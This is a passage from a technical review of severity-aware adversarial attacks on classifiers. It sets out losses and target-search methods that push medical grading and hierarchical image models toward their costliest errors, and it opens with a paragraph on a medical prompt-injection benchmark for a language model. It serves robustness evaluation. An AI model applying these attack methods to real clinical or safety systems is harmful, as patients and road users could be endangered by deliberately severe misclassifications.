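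The absolute rates in MPIB are not very reliable. For direct injection against Qwen-2.5-32B, the main judge gave a severe rating in 63.2% of its valid judgments, while two alternative judges gave none. The main judge also returned unusable output in 27.2% of cases, which Lee and colleagues counted as worst-case harm in the table's figures. The contrast between direct and indirect injection is more reliable. In all three tested configurations of the main judge, the share of answers rated exactly 2 was 24.6 to 47.5 percentage points larger under indirect injection. MPIB's method of measurement is useful here, but its results are not evidence about attacks that accept any error, because its attackers were trying to cause clinical harm.

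### A grader with a single score

Untargeted attacks tend to cause mild errors, and the reason is easiest to see in a model that computes one number and compares it with thresholds. For example, a model might grade photographs of eyes using a linear score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ with thresholds at 1, 2, 3 and 4. A score below 1 means grade 0, between 1 and 2 means grade 1, and so on, up to grade 4 for scores above 4. If a photograph of a grade 3 eye has a score of 3.7, the model grades it correctly.

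With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can shift every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the score. The score then rises by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, the sum of the absolute weights. If that norm is 20, the attacker can move the score by up to 20ε in either direction, provided no pixel hits the end of its valid range. The attacker can reach each label with a budget just above the one shown. The costs come from the asymmetric matrix of Dvora and colleagues.

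| New label | Change in score | Budget ε | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 | +0.3 | 0.015 | 4 |
| Grade 2 | −0.7 | 0.035 | 8 |
| Grade 1 | −1.7 | 0.085 | 12 |
| Grade 0 | −2.7 | 0.135 | 16 |

In this example, the easiest error to cause has the lowest cost, and the hardest has the highest. At ε = 0.09, the attacker can produce any score from 1.9 to 5.5. An attack on the nearest boundary raises the score and over-grades the eye by one step, at a cost of 4. Lowering the score instead can under-grade the eye by two steps, at a cost of 12.

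A larger budget does not help an attack that moves the score in the wrong direction, because raising the score further only pushes the input deeper into grade 4.

Severity also depends on when the attack stops. If the original score were 3.3, the nearest boundary would be the one with grade 2. An attack that stopped at the first wrong label would cause an error with a cost of 8, but one that used the full budget of 0.09 would lower the score to 1.5, which is grade 1 and has a cost of 12. Two evaluators could therefore report different severities for the same untargeted method if only one of them stopped early.

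### The pull of the runner-up

Most classifiers compute a separate logit for each class, so an attack can in principle jump from grade 3 to grade 0 without passing through the grades between. The usual loss still favours the nearest competitor. Differentiating the cross-entropy gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x, y) = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \left(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Each term is the direction that raises one wrong logit relative to the true one, weighted by the probability the classifier gives to that wrong class. In the earlier example of a grade 3 photograph, grades 0, 1, 2 and 4 have probabilities of 0.011, 0.030, 0.222 and 0.134. Grade 2 therefore gets 56% of the total weight, grade 4 gets 34% and grade 0 gets 3%. As the attack raises the probability of grade 2, the weight on grade 2 tends to grow. The margin loss is even more concentrated, because it uses only the highest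 wrong logit at each step.

Hou, Han and Li (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, derive a closely related formula and conclude that untargeted attacks are in effect targeted at the most similar classes. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, untargeted PGD made the classifier label more than 40% of dog images as cats, compared with the 11% expected if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. They also cite Carlini's argument that an untargeted attack is just an efficient way of trying every target and keeping the closest.

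The pattern also appears with a thousand classes. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) collected 289,244 altered images that they had made on one network and that fooled another. About 71% received one of the top five labels predicted for the original image. Of the altered dog images, 84.6% stayed within the 130 canine classes. A large group makes that easier, but 44.3% of hoofed mammals also stayed within their group, which has only 17 classes. The perturbation budget was 38/255, almost five times the usual 8/255, so a tight budget doesn't explain why the new labels stayed so close to the original ones.

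However, confusing similar classes is not always a mild error. Ozbulak and colleagues contrast confusing two brown dog breeds with misreading a road sign, which could cause an accident.

### When the attacker must leave the group

Ma and colleagues measured how mild the errors from untargeted attacks are and how much more severe they could have been, using groups of classes instead of an ordinal scale. CIFAR-10 has two groups, six animals and four vehicles. CIFAR-100 has twenty groups, such as fish, trees and people, with five classes each. They ran 20 steps of untargeted PGD at ε = 8/255 and counted how many of the wrong labels belonged to the correct group. TRADES, in the last column, is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a model's outputs on original and altered images.

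| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 84.46% | 83.75% | 77.39% |
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 80.00% | 75.56% | 77.14% |
| CIFAR-100, unaltered | 33.71% | 35.57% | 34.84% |
| CIFAR-100, attacked | 36.80% | 39.06% | 38.22% |

Ma and colleagues compare these shares with the chance of picking the correct group at random, which is 50% for CIFAR-10 and 5% for CIFAR-100. A wrong class picked at random would fall in the correct group about 47% of the time for CIFAR-10 and 4% for CIFAR-100.

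In total, an untargeted attack degrades group-level robustness much more than an unaltered image does. They also infer that it does no better, which is roughly true only per error. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier put 1.07% of unaltered images in the wrong group and 20.27% of attacked ones. If an error has severity 1 when it leaves the group and 0 when it stays, mean severity per error hardly changed, while mean severity per image rose nineteenfold.

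Their own attack tries each class outside the correct group in turn, running targeted PGD toward it from a random point within the budget. It stops as soon as one target works. On CIFAR-100 this means up to 95 targets and 1,900 steps per image, so they used 1,000 randomly chosen test images instead of the full test set. The attack treats all outside classes as equally bad and does not search for the worst one. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) had already described an attack that excludes wrong labels from the correct label's group, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes divided into 11 groups.

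The next table shows group-level accuracy, the share of images that keep a label from the correct group. For the search, Ma and colleagues count an image toward this share if no target outside the group worked.

| Dataset and training | Untargeted PGD | Search through outside targets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 79.73% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 87.40% | 72.00% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 88.15% | 79.76% |
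| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 24.89% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 37.80% | 24.60% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial with outside targets | 41.30% | 22.10% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 41.47% | 30.00% |

The first row shows that an attacker could make an undefended classifier confuse animals with vehicles on every image. The untargeted attack causes this confusion on only one image in five.

For the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, the group-level figure drops from 37.80% to 24.60%. The second figure comes from only 1,000 images, so it has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, far smaller than the drop. Extra steps do not explain the drop, since 200 steps of untargeted PGD still left 37.02%. Extra attempts may explain some of it, because the search gets up to 95 fresh random starts and a single untargeted run gets one. The paper also gives identical untargeted group-level figures for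 budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, which is apparently a misprint. The 37.80% probably belongs to 8/255, where longer runs gave very similar results.

The weak attack also made the worse defence look better. For the row "adversarial with outside targets", Ma and colleagues trained the model on attacks aimed at random classes outside the correct group. This model did 3.5 points better than ordinary adversarial training under untargeted PGD, but 2.5 points worse under the search. The 2.5-point gap is small for a sample of 1,000, but it recurred with 50, 100 and 200 steps, and it was 4.4 points under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

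### A separate network for the groups

The same reversal happened to the defence that Ma and colleagues proposed, the hierarchical adversarially robust (HAR) network. One network predicts the group, and a further network for each group predicts the class within it. The probability of a class is the product of the two:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x, \text{group}) \cdot P(\text{group} \mid x)$$

HAR trains each of its networks separately with adversarial training, so the group network specializes in the boundaries that matter most. On CIFAR-10, HAR looked slightly worse than a single network under untargeted PGD (86.38% against 87.40%) but was clearly better under the search (79.52% against 72.00%). On a 25-class subset of CIFAR-100 with five groups, the gain under the search was about ten points, from 42.20% to 52.32%.

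On the full CIFAR-100, the gain almost disappeared. HAR scored 25.80% against the single network's 24.60% with 20-step attacks, and 24.40% against 24.00% with 200-step attacks. With TRADES, the 200-step difference was 0.1 points. These results don't support Ma and colleagues' description of the improvement on CIFAR-100 as significant. HAR also lowered exact-class accuracy on unaltered images from 58.62% to 48.53%, and it needed 21 networks with about four times as many parameters in total as the single network.

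An attacker who knows the design can also attack only the group network. This attack was weaker against the adversarially trained HAR network, leaving group-level accuracy at 29.96% instead of 24.40%. But it was stronger against a HAR network without adversarial training, where it reduced group-level accuracy to zero instead of 3.30%. Any test of such a design should include both attacks.

### Drifting between classes

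Some untargeted attacks do not move directly toward the nearest class. Tariolle and Yger describe "class drift" in black-box attacks that only lower the probability of the true class. The lost probability spreads over the other classes, and the altered image moves from one class's region toward another's without settling in any, which wastes queries to the model.

Their remedy is to run the untargeted attack for a few steps, see which wrong class is leading, and target that class until the attack succeeds or runs out of steps. On ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, this raised one attack's success rate from 43% to 70% and another's from 81% to 94%. They also compared the perturbations with those of an attack aimed from the start at the class where the untargeted attack would end up. For the first attack, the remedy raised the cosine similarity between the two from 0.17 to 0.87, where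 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

The first attack always settled on the class that ranked second for the unaltered image, and the other did so in 64% of runs. Skipping the exploration and targeting the original runner-up worked nearly as well. So the improvement makes an untargeted attack more efficient by committing it to the closest competing class, which is often a mild error. Tariolle and Yger measured success and the number of steps but not severity, so it is unknown whether drifting attacks end in more severe errors.

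Drift depends on the loss and on the classifier. An attack that used the margin loss gained nothing from the remedy, because that loss already follows the strongest competing class. On two adversarially trained classifiers, choosing a target made no significant difference, since for most images the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or never did. Tariolle and Yger expect less drift when there are fewer classes, and a five-grade scale allows little of it.

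### When the gap closes

An untargeted attack does as much damage as a severity-aware one when only one wrong label is within reach. This is true of the one-score grader for any ε between 0.015 and 0.035, which includes the common budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). Hardening a classifier tends to narrow the difference between the two attacks, because it puts more labels out of reach. On CIFAR-10, the gap between untargeted PGD and the search was 79.7 points for the ordinary model, 15.4 for the adversarially trained one and 8.4 for TRADES.

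The gap also closes if the nearest wrong class is the costliest, as "no risk" can be for the child at low risk of maltreatment. If a grader that outputs a single score correctly gives grade 4, the top of the scale, any successful attack must lower the score, and an attack that uses its whole budget reaches the lowest grade that budget allows.

Another way to close the gap is to include the costs in the attack's loss. Ma and colleagues added a second cross-entropy term, computed on the groups by summing the probabilities of their classes. On a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, plain untargeted PGD left group-level accuracy at 84.11%. The extra term lowered it to 77.97%, close to the full search's 77.44%, without trying each target separately. But a model trained with the same loss kept 81.12% under the group-aware attack and only 22.34% under the search. An attack with a cost-aware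 loss can therefore miss most of the group-level errors that a search finds on a model trained with that loss.

It is less clear how much extra distortion a chosen label requires. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, prove that, under certain assumptions, the extra ℓ2 distance needed to reach a chosen class is at most about

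$$\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\pi}\ln\frac{1}{V_0}}$$

where V₀ is the smallest share of the input space that the classifier assigns to any class. For a share of 1%, this is about 1.2. The extra distance does not grow with the number of pixels, whereas the total distance does if the average change per pixel stays the same. For large images, a chosen error should therefore need little more distortion than any error at all.

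The proof assumes that each class is spread fairly evenly over the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues show that this is false for real images, so their experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. They trained networks on AI-generated images and on photographs of seeds and of food, at sizes from 64 to 400 pixels a side. The extra distortion needed to reach a chosen class shrank as the images grew, although some classes remained much harder to reach than others.

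If this holds for disease grades, an attacker who insists on a severe error gives up fewer successes. The gap in harm between this attack and an untargeted one widens, because severe errors become possible on more images while the untargeted attack still takes the nearest label. However, none of the three datasets has ordered classes. In the one-score grader, reaching grade 0 takes nine times the budget of reaching grade 4, regardless of the photograph's pixel count, because the attack has to push the score past every grade in between.

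## Attacks aimed at the costliest classes

A severity-aware attacker can target the costly labels one at a time, starting with the costliest, or push the image toward a set of them in a single run. The first method needs only targeted PGD and a list of targets, while the second needs a different loss.

### Worst label first

The search works through the wrong labels in order of cost:

1. Sort the wrong classes by C(y, k), from the highest cost to the lowest.
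2. Run targeted PGD toward the first class on the list.
3. If the classifier predicts that class, stop and record its cost.
4. If it does not, return to the original image and try the next class.
5. If every run fails, record a cost of 0.

For a grade 3 eye under the asymmetric matrix, the targets in order are grade 0 (cost 16), grade 1 (12), grade 2 (8) and grade 4 (4). Suppose the attacker has a budget of 0.09 against the one-score grader. Reaching grade 0 takes 0.135, so the first run fails. Grade 1 takes 0.085, so the second run succeeds. The search ends there with a cost of 12, without trying grades 2 and 4, which are also within reach.

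The first success is the costliest error that this attack can find. Every class ahead of it on the list has already failed, and every class behind it costs the same or less. If T(x) is the set of classes toward which a run would succeed, the search records

$$\max_{k \in T(x)} C(y, k)$$

This is a lower bound on W, the highest cost any attacker could cause within the budget, because PGD can miss a reachable label.

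A run that misses its target label can still cause a costly misclassification. In the example, the run aimed at grade 0 lowers the score from 3.7 to 1.9, which already means grade 1. An evaluator should therefore record the costliest label that appears at any step of any run, and stop once no remaining target costs more than that label.

With K classes, the search needs at most K − 1 runs. For five grades, that is four runs, or 80 gradient steps per image if each run takes 20. Running all four and keeping the costliest result would give the same answer, so trying the costliest labels first only saves time. It saves the most on an undefended classifier, where the first run usually succeeds. On a hardened classifier, the first runs often target labels that the search can't reach.

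### Easiest label first

Attacks that only need to cause some error try the most probable wrong classes first, rather than the costliest. In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) rank the wrong classes by their probability on the unaltered image, try the top three or five, and stop at the first success. On hardened classifiers, trying three targets achieved 99.13% of the performance of all nine on CIFAR-10, and 99.49% of the performance of all 99 on CIFAR-100. Together, the short list and early stopping cut computing time on CIFAR-100 by 98.51%.

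*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) gave each restart of PGD its own target class, with the option of targeting only the most probable classes. The black-box attack of Tariolle and Yger narrows the targets furthest, to a single class that it can choose after only five steps.

These shortcuts make sense when any error is enough, but they can miss the worst ones. For the grade 3 photograph from the earlier examples, the other grades in order of score are 2, 4, 1 and 0. A search limited to three targets never tries grade 0. Even a search over all four would stop at grade 2 if that run succeeded, for a cost of 8, without checking whether it could reach a cost of 16.

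The score can still break ties. If several classes have the same cost, the search can try the most probable first, and its first success will still be the costliest.

Aiming at another group of classes does not guarantee a harmful error either. In *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) attack a classifier that first sorts images into eight broad categories. Their attack aims at the second most probable category, regardless of how harmful the error would be. In one example, a vehicle becomes "clothes", the easiest category to reach, because the attack shifts the classifier's attention to the person inside.

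### The least likely class

An older attack picks the class at the other end of the ranking. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, complained that untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting errors, such as one breed of sled dog for another. They chose as target

$$k_{LL} = \arg\min_k \; p(k \mid x)$$

and lowered the cross-entropy for that class in small steps. Each step moved every pixel value by one brightness level, with 10 steps for a budget of eight levels. They expected the least likely class to be very different from the true one in a well-trained classifier, so that a dog might become an aeroplane.

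Kurakin and colleagues ran the attack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The classifier mislabeled most of them even at fairly small budgets. The comparison covers only accuracy, not how often the classifier predicted the chosen class.

The least likely class is not always the costliest, as with the ratings of children at risk. If a classifier gives a grade 2 eye probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.60, 0.17 and 0.03 for grades 0 to 4, the attack targets grade 4 because it is the least likely. Under the asymmetric matrix, that error costs 6, while predicting grade 0 would cost 12.

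Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, add that the least likely class can depend on incidental features of the image, such as a background pattern. They fix the target for each true class in advance, using language models to find the class whose name is least similar in meaning. A cost matrix can fix targets in the same way, based on the harm of each error instead of similarity in meaning.

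Their experiments also show why the search needs a strong attack. On one undefended ImageNet classifier, a single-step attack reached the most similar class on 27% of images and the least similar on 1%, while PGD reached both on essentially every image. An evaluator who used only the single-step attack would wrongly conclude that the least similar classes could not be reached.

Some attackers choose a distant target for reasons unrelated to harm. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025), the attacker has a substitute model with a few coarse labels, such as "negative", while the victim model uses finer ones. A small change might alter the coarse label but not the victim's. The attack therefore aims for the farthest coarse label, and first alters the words whose removal most raises that label's probability.

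### How much of the list is worth trying

In *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022) measured how much sorting and early stopping help when the aim is to leave the true class's group. They compared 19 new methods with the search of Ma and colleagues, run in a fixed order. They tested on CIFAR-100, with 20 groups of five classes, and on 5,000 ImageNet images, with 558 groups averaging 1.79 classes. For each dataset, they attacked one ordinary and one adversarially trained network.

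Every PGD run took up to 100 steps at ε = 8/255 and stopped as soon as the predicted label fell outside the correct group. The same rule applied to the ordinary untargeted attack, so it counted as successful even if it left the group by chance. The table shows the share of images that the adversarially trained networks still labeled within the correct group, along with the computing time in minutes. All attacks in the table use cross-entropy.

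| Attack | CIFAR-100 | Time | ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | – | 64.2% | – |
| Untargeted PGD | 43.1% | 2 | 26.1% | 2 |
| Sorted by score, 1 target | 28.2% | 1 | 27.5% | 2 |
| Sorted by score, 3 targets | 26.1% | 4 | 22.5% | 6 |
| Sorted by score, 5 targets | 25.7% | 7 | 21.9% | 9 |
| Sorted by score, all targets | 25.4% | 138 | 20.6% | 1,530 |
| Fixed order, all targets | 25.4% | 170 | 20.6% | 2,030 |

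Sorting alone only cuts the time on CIFAR-100 from 170 minutes to 138, because it can't help with images that resist every target, and those images take up nearly all the remaining time. Trying 5 targets on each of them instead of 95 should cut the 138 minutes to about 5%, which matches the 7 minutes it takes.

In the row with one target, a single run toward the most probable outside class lowers the CIFAR-100 figure from 43.1% to 28.2%. That is most of the total drop, so the choice of target matters far more to the success of Ma and colleagues' search than its many random starts.

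On ImageNet, attacking with one target did slightly worse than untargeted PGD. Many ImageNet groups contain a single class, so an untargeted attack often leaves the group anyway. On the two undefended networks, attacking with one target pushed every image out of its group, while the best untargeted attack left 26.5% of images in the correct group on CIFAR-100 and 12.2% on ImageNet.

Kumano and colleagues advise against long target lists because the computing time would exclude researchers with fewer resources. Stopping early is safe in their setting because every class outside the group counts the same. They grouped the classes by visual similarity and left grouping by danger to future work, although their motivating example is a car that mistakes a cat for a 120 km/h minimum speed sign.

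### One run against a whole group

A single run can also push the image out of the group G that contains its true class, if the loss covers all the classes in G. Kumano and colleagues tested 15 losses, which differ in how they combine these classes. Some use only the highest class score in G, some add up all the scores, and some use LogSumExp, $\log \sum_{i \in G} e^{z_i}$, where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$. LogSumExp is a smooth version of the maximum that gives more weight to larger scores.

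The table shows the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network's group accuracy after a 100-step attack with each loss. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| What the loss combines | Strongest class | Sum | LogSumExp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, compared with $z_o$ | 28.2% | 35.4% | 27.8% |
| Probabilities, compared with $p_o$ | 32.3% | 27.1% | 28.5% |
| Probability × logit, compared with $p_o z_o$ | 30.0% | **26.3%** | 28.7% |
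| Probabilities, then one logarithm | – | 27.1% | 30.2% |
| Logits, then one softmax over the groups | – | 49.6% | – |
| Separate cross-entropies | 34.6% | 72.1% | 74.5% |

The best of them maximizes

$$-\sum_{i \in G} p_i z_i + p_o z_o$$

It took one minute and came within a percentage point of the full search, which took 138 minutes. On ImageNet it left 21.7%, compared with 20.6% for the full search. If the attacker can take only one step, the LogSumExp of the logits works best, at 51.2% on CIFAR-100. Over many steps, an attack that uses only the strongest class may swing back and forth between classes in the group, because another can rise when it lowers one.

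Adding up the cross-entropies barely works at all. It left 72.1% of images in the correct group, compared with 76.5% without any attack. The derivative of the loss explains why. For a class i in the group,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\Big(-\sum_{j \in G} \log p_j\Big) = |G|\,p_i - 1$$

In a group of five, the derivative is positive whenever $p_i$ is above 0.2. If the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the derivative is 3.5, so the attack raises the logit it should lower. The loss can keep growing while the label stays correct, because it also grows when the other four classes become less probable. Kumano and colleagues describe this as a conflict between the cross-entropies, in which each term lowers the logit of its own class and raises the logits of all the others, including those in the same group.

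The attacker can remove the conflict by adding up the probabilities before taking the logarithm. If P is the group's total probability, the derivative of −log P is −p_i(1 − P)/P, which is negative for every class in the group. This loss left 27.1%.

Summing the logits causes a different problem. Similar classes tend to have positive logits, so their sum is often larger than the true class's logit. The group's probability then approaches 1 sooner, and the gradient of the loss vanishes. The resulting attack left 49.6%, so it is weaker than untargeted PGD.

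### Distant classes and whole branches

Instead of separating one group from the rest, an attack can use distances in a label tree. Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, derive such attacks by changing which classes enter the cross-entropy. Let d(y, k) be the number of levels up to the smallest shared group. The first attack keeps only the true class and the classes at a distance of at least h:

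$$L_{\text{far}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y} + \sum_{k:\, d(y,k) \ge h} e^{z_k}}$$

Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{far}} = \sum_{k:\, d(y,k) \ge h} q_k\,(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y)$$

where $q_k$ is the softmax over the classes that remain. This has the same form as the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy, but the nearby classes have no weight, so the attack no longer moves toward the runner-up just because it is close. With h = 1 the loss includes every class and is the ordinary one.

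However, the loss also leaves out the nearby classes. As the attack lowers $z_y$, the classifier can end up predicting a class close to the true one, which is a mild error even though the loss has gone up.

The branch attack avoids this by treating whole branches of the tree as classes. The probability of a branch is the sum of the probabilities of its classes, so the natural loss is −log P(B), where B is the branch at height h that contains the true class. To save time, Jeanneret and colleagues represent each branch by its highest logit m, which approximates the LogSumExp of all its logits:

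$$L_{\text{branch}} = -\log \frac{e^{m(B)}}{\sum_{B'} e^{m(B')}}$$

The sum in the denominator covers all branches at height h. If a close relative of the true class gets the highest logit in B, the attack starts to lower that logit too.

They tested both attacks on iNaturalist-H, a collection of photographs of 1,010 plant and animal species. Its tree has eight levels, from species through genus, family, order, class, phylum and kingdom to a common root. The classifiers were adversarially trained networks, and each attack ran for 50 steps on the images they had labelled correctly.

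They measure severity by the average mistake, which is the mean tree distance between the true and predicted species over all misclassified images. Among images on which the attack succeeded, the branch attack raised this average by 0.86 to 1.67 levels over PGD, depending on h, but it succeeded less often.

The main results table shows a much smaller effect. At ε = 8/255, the average mistake rises only from 3.71 under PGD to at most 3.92 under the branch attack. But these averages include images that the classifier got wrong before any attack, and the network mislabelled 80.35% of the unaltered validation images. Subtracting those errors from the published averages gives approximate figures for the correctly labelled images that the attacks changed:

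| Attack at ε = 8/255 | Success rate | Severity per success | Mean attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78% | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Distant classes, h = 3 | 73% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Distant classes, h = 6 | 63% | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Branches, h = 3 (orders) | 71% | 4.5 | **3.2** |
| Branches, h = 6 (kingdoms) | 48% | **5.1** | 2.4 |

Severity here is measured by tree distance. The attack on kingdoms has the highest tree distance per success, but it fails on about half of the images, so its mean over all images is lower than that of ordinary PGD. Attacks aimed at orders do the most damage overall.

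Many successes of the attack on kingdoms also did not achieve its aim of changing the predicted kingdom. An error that crosses into another kingdom has a distance of 7, so an average distance of 5.1 means that at least three in ten errors did not cross. The published accuracy counts any wrong species as a success for the attack, even if the branch is still right.

The choice of which images to average over also matters when classifiers are not under attack. According to *Hier-COS* (2025), averaging the tree distance over only the misclassified images can favour a model that makes more but milder mistakes. Averaging over all images favours the model with the higher accuracy and can hide how severe its errors are. Both averages also depend on the shape of the tree, which makes results on different datasets hard to compare.

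### Training from coarse to fine

Jeanneret and colleagues also proposed a defence, Curriculum for Hierarchical Adversarial Training (CHAT). The network first learns to tell kingdoms apart, then phyla, and so on down to species, with adversarial training at every stage. When training moves down a level, each new class starts with its parent's weights, so a species starts with those of its genus. The network is already learning species by 35% of the training steps.

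On the test set, CHAT raised accuracy under the three kinds of hierarchical attack by an average of 1.45 to 1.91 percentage points and lowered the average mistake by 0.16 to 0.18, but the networks compared also differed in other training settings. With the same settings and a budget of 4/255, CHAT raised accuracy under PGD from 11.07% to 12.15% and accuracy on unaltered images from 29.64% to 34.11%. Most of the gain came from the coarse-to-fine order, since a version without the copied weights reached 11.90% and 34.02%.

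CHAT lowered the average mistake, but successful attacks remained about as severe. Subtracting the errors made before the attack, as above, gives a severity per success at ε = 8/255 of about 3.5 with CHAT and 3.4 without it under PGD. Under the branch attack on orders, it is 4.5 in both cases. At the two smaller budgets, the difference is about 0.1 levels or less. CHAT mostly made the classifier's ordinary errors less severe, reducing their average distance from 3.76 to 3.49.

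In a harder test, Jeanneret and colleagues added the branch attack on orders to AutoAttack and attacked every image whose order the classifier had predicted correctly, even if it got the species wrong. At ε = 8/255, the average mistake reached 4.92 without CHAT and 4.76 with it. These averages include images whose order was misclassified before the attack, so ordinary errors may again account for part of the remaining gap.

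Newer models have the same weakness at the level of groups. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that labels an image by comparing it with written class names. They found that versions hardened only on the individual classes did poorly when the attack aimed at the parent classes. Their training attacks up to six levels of the tree with a single perturbation, whereas CHAT attacks the levels one at a time. Under AutoAttack at a small budget of 1/255, accuracy on the parent classes rose from 47.20% to 57.13%. Accuracy without an attack rose almost as much, from 61.80% to 71.68%, so the attack still lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

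### Both designs on ordered grades

On a disease scale, a natural set of severe errors is "at least two grades too low":

$$S(y) = \{k : k \le y - 2\}$$

An eye is graded at least two steps too low when a grade 2 eye is graded 0, a grade 3 eye is graded 0 or 1, or a grade 4 eye is graded 0, 1 or 2. These are exactly the errors that cost 12 or more under the asymmetric matrix. An eye of grade 0 or 1 can't be graded two steps too low, so the evaluator should report the result as a share of the eyes whose true grade is 2 to 4.

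The set S(y) depends on the true grade y, so it does not split the scale into fixed groups. For example, grade 1 is a severe error for a grade 3 eye but a mild one for a grade 2 eye. The distant-class loss can be used with S(y) in place of the distant species. For the branch loss, the attacker can treat S(y) as one branch and all other grades as another, and increase −log(1 − P(S)), where P(S) is the total probability of the set.

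Attacks A and B on the grade 3 photograph show what these losses register.

| Loss | Original | Attack A (grade 4) | Attack B (grade 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| True grade against the set | 0.07 | 0.17 | 1.35 |
| All other grades against the set | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.87 |

Both new losses are far higher under attack B. The distant-class loss also rises a little under attack A, which brought grades 0 and 1 closer only by lowering the true grade. The two-branch loss stays almost the same under attack A.

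The two-branch loss can still mislead. If grades 0 and 1 each have a probability of 0.27 and grade 2 has 0.46, the set has most of the probability, but the label is grade 2. A margin has no such gap:

$$\max_{k \in S(y)} z_k - \max_{k \notin S(y)} z_k$$

Apart from ties, this is positive exactly when the classifier predicts a label in the set. It is −3 for both the original photograph and attack A's result, and +1 after attack B.

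Summed cross-entropies fail here for the same reason as on CIFAR-100. On the original photograph, grades 2, 3 and 4 lie outside the set, and grade 3, the correct label, has a probability of 0.603. The derivative with respect to grade 3's logit is 3 × 0.603 − 1 = 0.81, so the attack would begin by raising that logit.

An attack that targets a set of grades treats them all alike, so it may produce grade 1 when grade 0 is also achievable. The attacker can avoid this by targeting {0} first and adding grade 1 only if that run fails, which returns to the search in order of cost. The attacker can also weight each grade by its cost within a single loss, but this requires a full cost matrix.

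Kumano and colleagues and Jeanneret and colleagues tested their methods only on classes arranged in groups or trees. Their experiments cover target searches sorted by score, early stopping, the 15 single-run losses, and the attacks on distant classes and branches. Neither paper tested the adaptations to ordered grades, which sort the targets by cost and replace a group with "at least two grades too low". The search logic does not depend on the kind of labels, but the success rates and the ranking of the losses may well differ on a five-grade scale. Because each image has only four wrong grades, an evaluator can run the full search on every image and check any faster attack against it.

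## Attacks that maximise expected cost

A search through targets uses the cost matrix only to put the targets in order. An attacker can also build the costs into the loss, so that a single run of PGD weighs all the errors at once. The most direct loss is the average cost of the possible labels for the true class y, weighted by their probabilities:

$$J(x) = \sum_k C(y,k)\,p_k(x)$$

Chen, Al Kontar and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, say that a cost-sensitive classifier should minimize the same sum in training, whereas the attacker maximizes it. J fixes the true class and averages over the labels, unlike R(k | x) in the minimum-expected-cost rule, which fixes the label and averages over the possible true classes.

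Under the asymmetric matrix, J is 2.85 for the original grade 3 photograph, 4.34 after attack A and 10.87 after attack B. Cross-entropy is the same for both attacks.

### The pull of each class

Raising the logit of class j raises $p_j$ at the rate $p_j(1-p_j)$ and lowers every other $p_k$ at the rate $p_k p_j$. Multiplying these rates by the costs and adding them up gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_j} = p_j\,C(y,j) - p_j\sum_k p_k\,C(y,k) = p_j\,\big(C(y,j) - J\big)$$

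The attack raises the logit of any class whose cost is above the current expected cost and lowers the logit of any class whose cost is below it. The true class has a cost of 0, so the attack always lowers its logit. Each class's influence on the attack is also proportional to its probability, so a class with almost no probability has almost no influence, however high its cost.

The table shows one step on the grade 3 photograph, with a step size of 1. In this simplified example, the attacker can move each logit separately, which a real attacker can't do because they change pixels.

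| Grade | Cost | Probability | Gradient | New probability | Next gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.011 | +0.15 | 0.013 | +0.12 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.030 | +0.27 | 0.039 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.222 | +1.14 | 0.686 | +0.84 |
| 3 (true) | 0 | 0.603 | −1.72 | 0.107 | −0.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.134 | +0.15 | 0.155 | −0.43 |

The step changes the predicted label to grade 2, which has a cost of 8, and raises the expected cost J to 6.78. Grade 0 has twice the cost of grade 2, but its gradient is only 13% as large. The gradient for grade 4 changes sign after the step because its cost of 4 is now below J.

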